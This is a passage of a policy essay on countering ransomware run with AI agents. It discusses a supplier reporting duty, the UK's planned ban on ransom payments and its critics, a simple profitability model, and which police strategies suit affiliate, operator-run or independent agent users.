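There are good objections even to a narrow duty to report. Lawful security testers give agents similar instructions, so some reports would be about innocent people. Others would name customers whose keys had been stolen. A company that fears punishment for missing a case may read more of its users' private conversations and report anything doubtful, which would give police too many weak leads. Every new duty on commercial suppliers also gives criminals another reason to use open-weight models. Requiring companies to report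 only attacks they have already confirmed, with no duty to search for more, would reduce the first three problems but not the last.

### Britain's ban on ransom payments

A payment ban applies to the victim, so it works the same way whether a person or an agent carried out the attack. In January 2025, Britain's Home Office consulted on proposals to ban payments by the public sector and critical infrastructure, create a "payment prevention regime" for other victims, and make reporting compulsory.

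On 3 December 2026 the UK government said it would go ahead with the ban on ransom payments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), hospitals, schools, councils and critical infrastructure companies would not be allowed to pay, and medium and large businesses would have to report attacks. The measures are due to go into the National Security Bill, so they are not yet law.

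The UK has weakened its plan for ransomware reporting. Martin (2026) explains in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that victims not covered by the payment ban would originally have had to tell officials before paying, which would have let the government block some payments. Now they would have to disclose a payment only after making it. They would file a first report within 72 hours of discovering an attack and another after 28 days. The 72-hour report should help police preserve evidence, but small businesses, the victims most at risk from cheaper attacks, wouldn't have to file one.

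Critics make several objections:

- **Attackers may not know who can't pay.** The government won't publish a full list of critical infrastructure companies, and a spokesperson did not answer when Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell.
- **Attackers may move to other victims.** Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might*, an opinion piece, expects them to turn to private companies, suppliers and smaller firms.
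- **Patients may suffer.** TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* points to the attack on Synnovis, a medical testing company, which contributed to a patient's death by delaying a blood test.
- **Attackers may get nastier.** Negotiators told TechRepublic that some would respond with more aggressive or personal threats.

The first two objections partly cancel out, because attackers who can't tell which companies are banned from paying can't easily avoid them. They can recognise a hospital or a school, though, so they are more likely to shift from those to other targets. The Synnovis case shows how dangerous a long disruption can be, but there was no ban at the time, and restoring a laboratory takes time even with a decryption key.

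AI agents add another problem, because cheaper attacks are harder to deter. In the earlier invented example, a fifth of victims pay $500,000, so an attempt brings in $100,000 on average. If a ban stops a share *q* of those payments, and *c* is the cost of an attempt, attacks remain profitable for the criminals as a whole while

(1 − *q*) × $100,000 > *c*

If each attempt costs $40,000, the ban makes attacks unprofitable when it stops more than 60% of payments. If each attempt costs $5,000, the ban would have to stop more than 95%. A ban that covers only some victims is unlikely to stop that many payments across all the organisations a group attacks. It could still greatly reduce what criminals earn, and so limit what they can spend on access, staff and computing.

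### Which strategy suits which arrangement?

The best strategy depends on who runs the agents. The ratings below are judgements about how much each approach could achieve, assuming police can't arrest anybody in Russia.

| Strategy | Agent-equipped affiliate | Operator-run agents | Independent agent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue operators | Strong: affiliates can give evidence against them | Mixed: an arrest could end the operation, but there are few witnesses | Not relevant: he has no operator |
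| Press model suppliers | Useful: their records can identify him | Strong, unless the operator runs an open-weight model | Strong, with the same exception |
| Strike cash-out services | Useful: each partner has to launder a share | Strong: the operator has to launder everything | Useful: he may have few other contacts |
| Restrict payments | Useful: both partners lose income | Useful: works even if the operator is out of reach | Limited: many of his victims may be small firms outside the ban |

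Police should mostly keep doing what they do now against affiliates who use AI agents. Supplier records would help, because a detective who already has the affiliate's instructions to his agent can offer him a deal from a much stronger position.

Investigators would have to change their approach most if operators ran the agents themselves. If the operator lives in Russia and employs only a few trusted people, police may never arrest anyone who can testify against him. They would do better to disrupt his access to AI models and follow the ransom to the people who cash it out. These launderers would become the most valuable people to arrest, since they might be the only outsiders who deal with him regularly. Charging the operator would still be worthwhile because it restricts where he can travel, and sanctions imposed alongside the charges can make it illegal to pay him.

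There may be too many independent agent users to pursue individually. Arresting one stops his attacks but leads to nobody else, and a full international investigation is hard to justify for somebody who extorts $25,000 at a time. Police would have to link many small cases through shared wallets, stolen keys or agent sellers, and prosecute the suppliers. Linking cases depends on small victims reporting attacks, which the British plan would leave voluntary.
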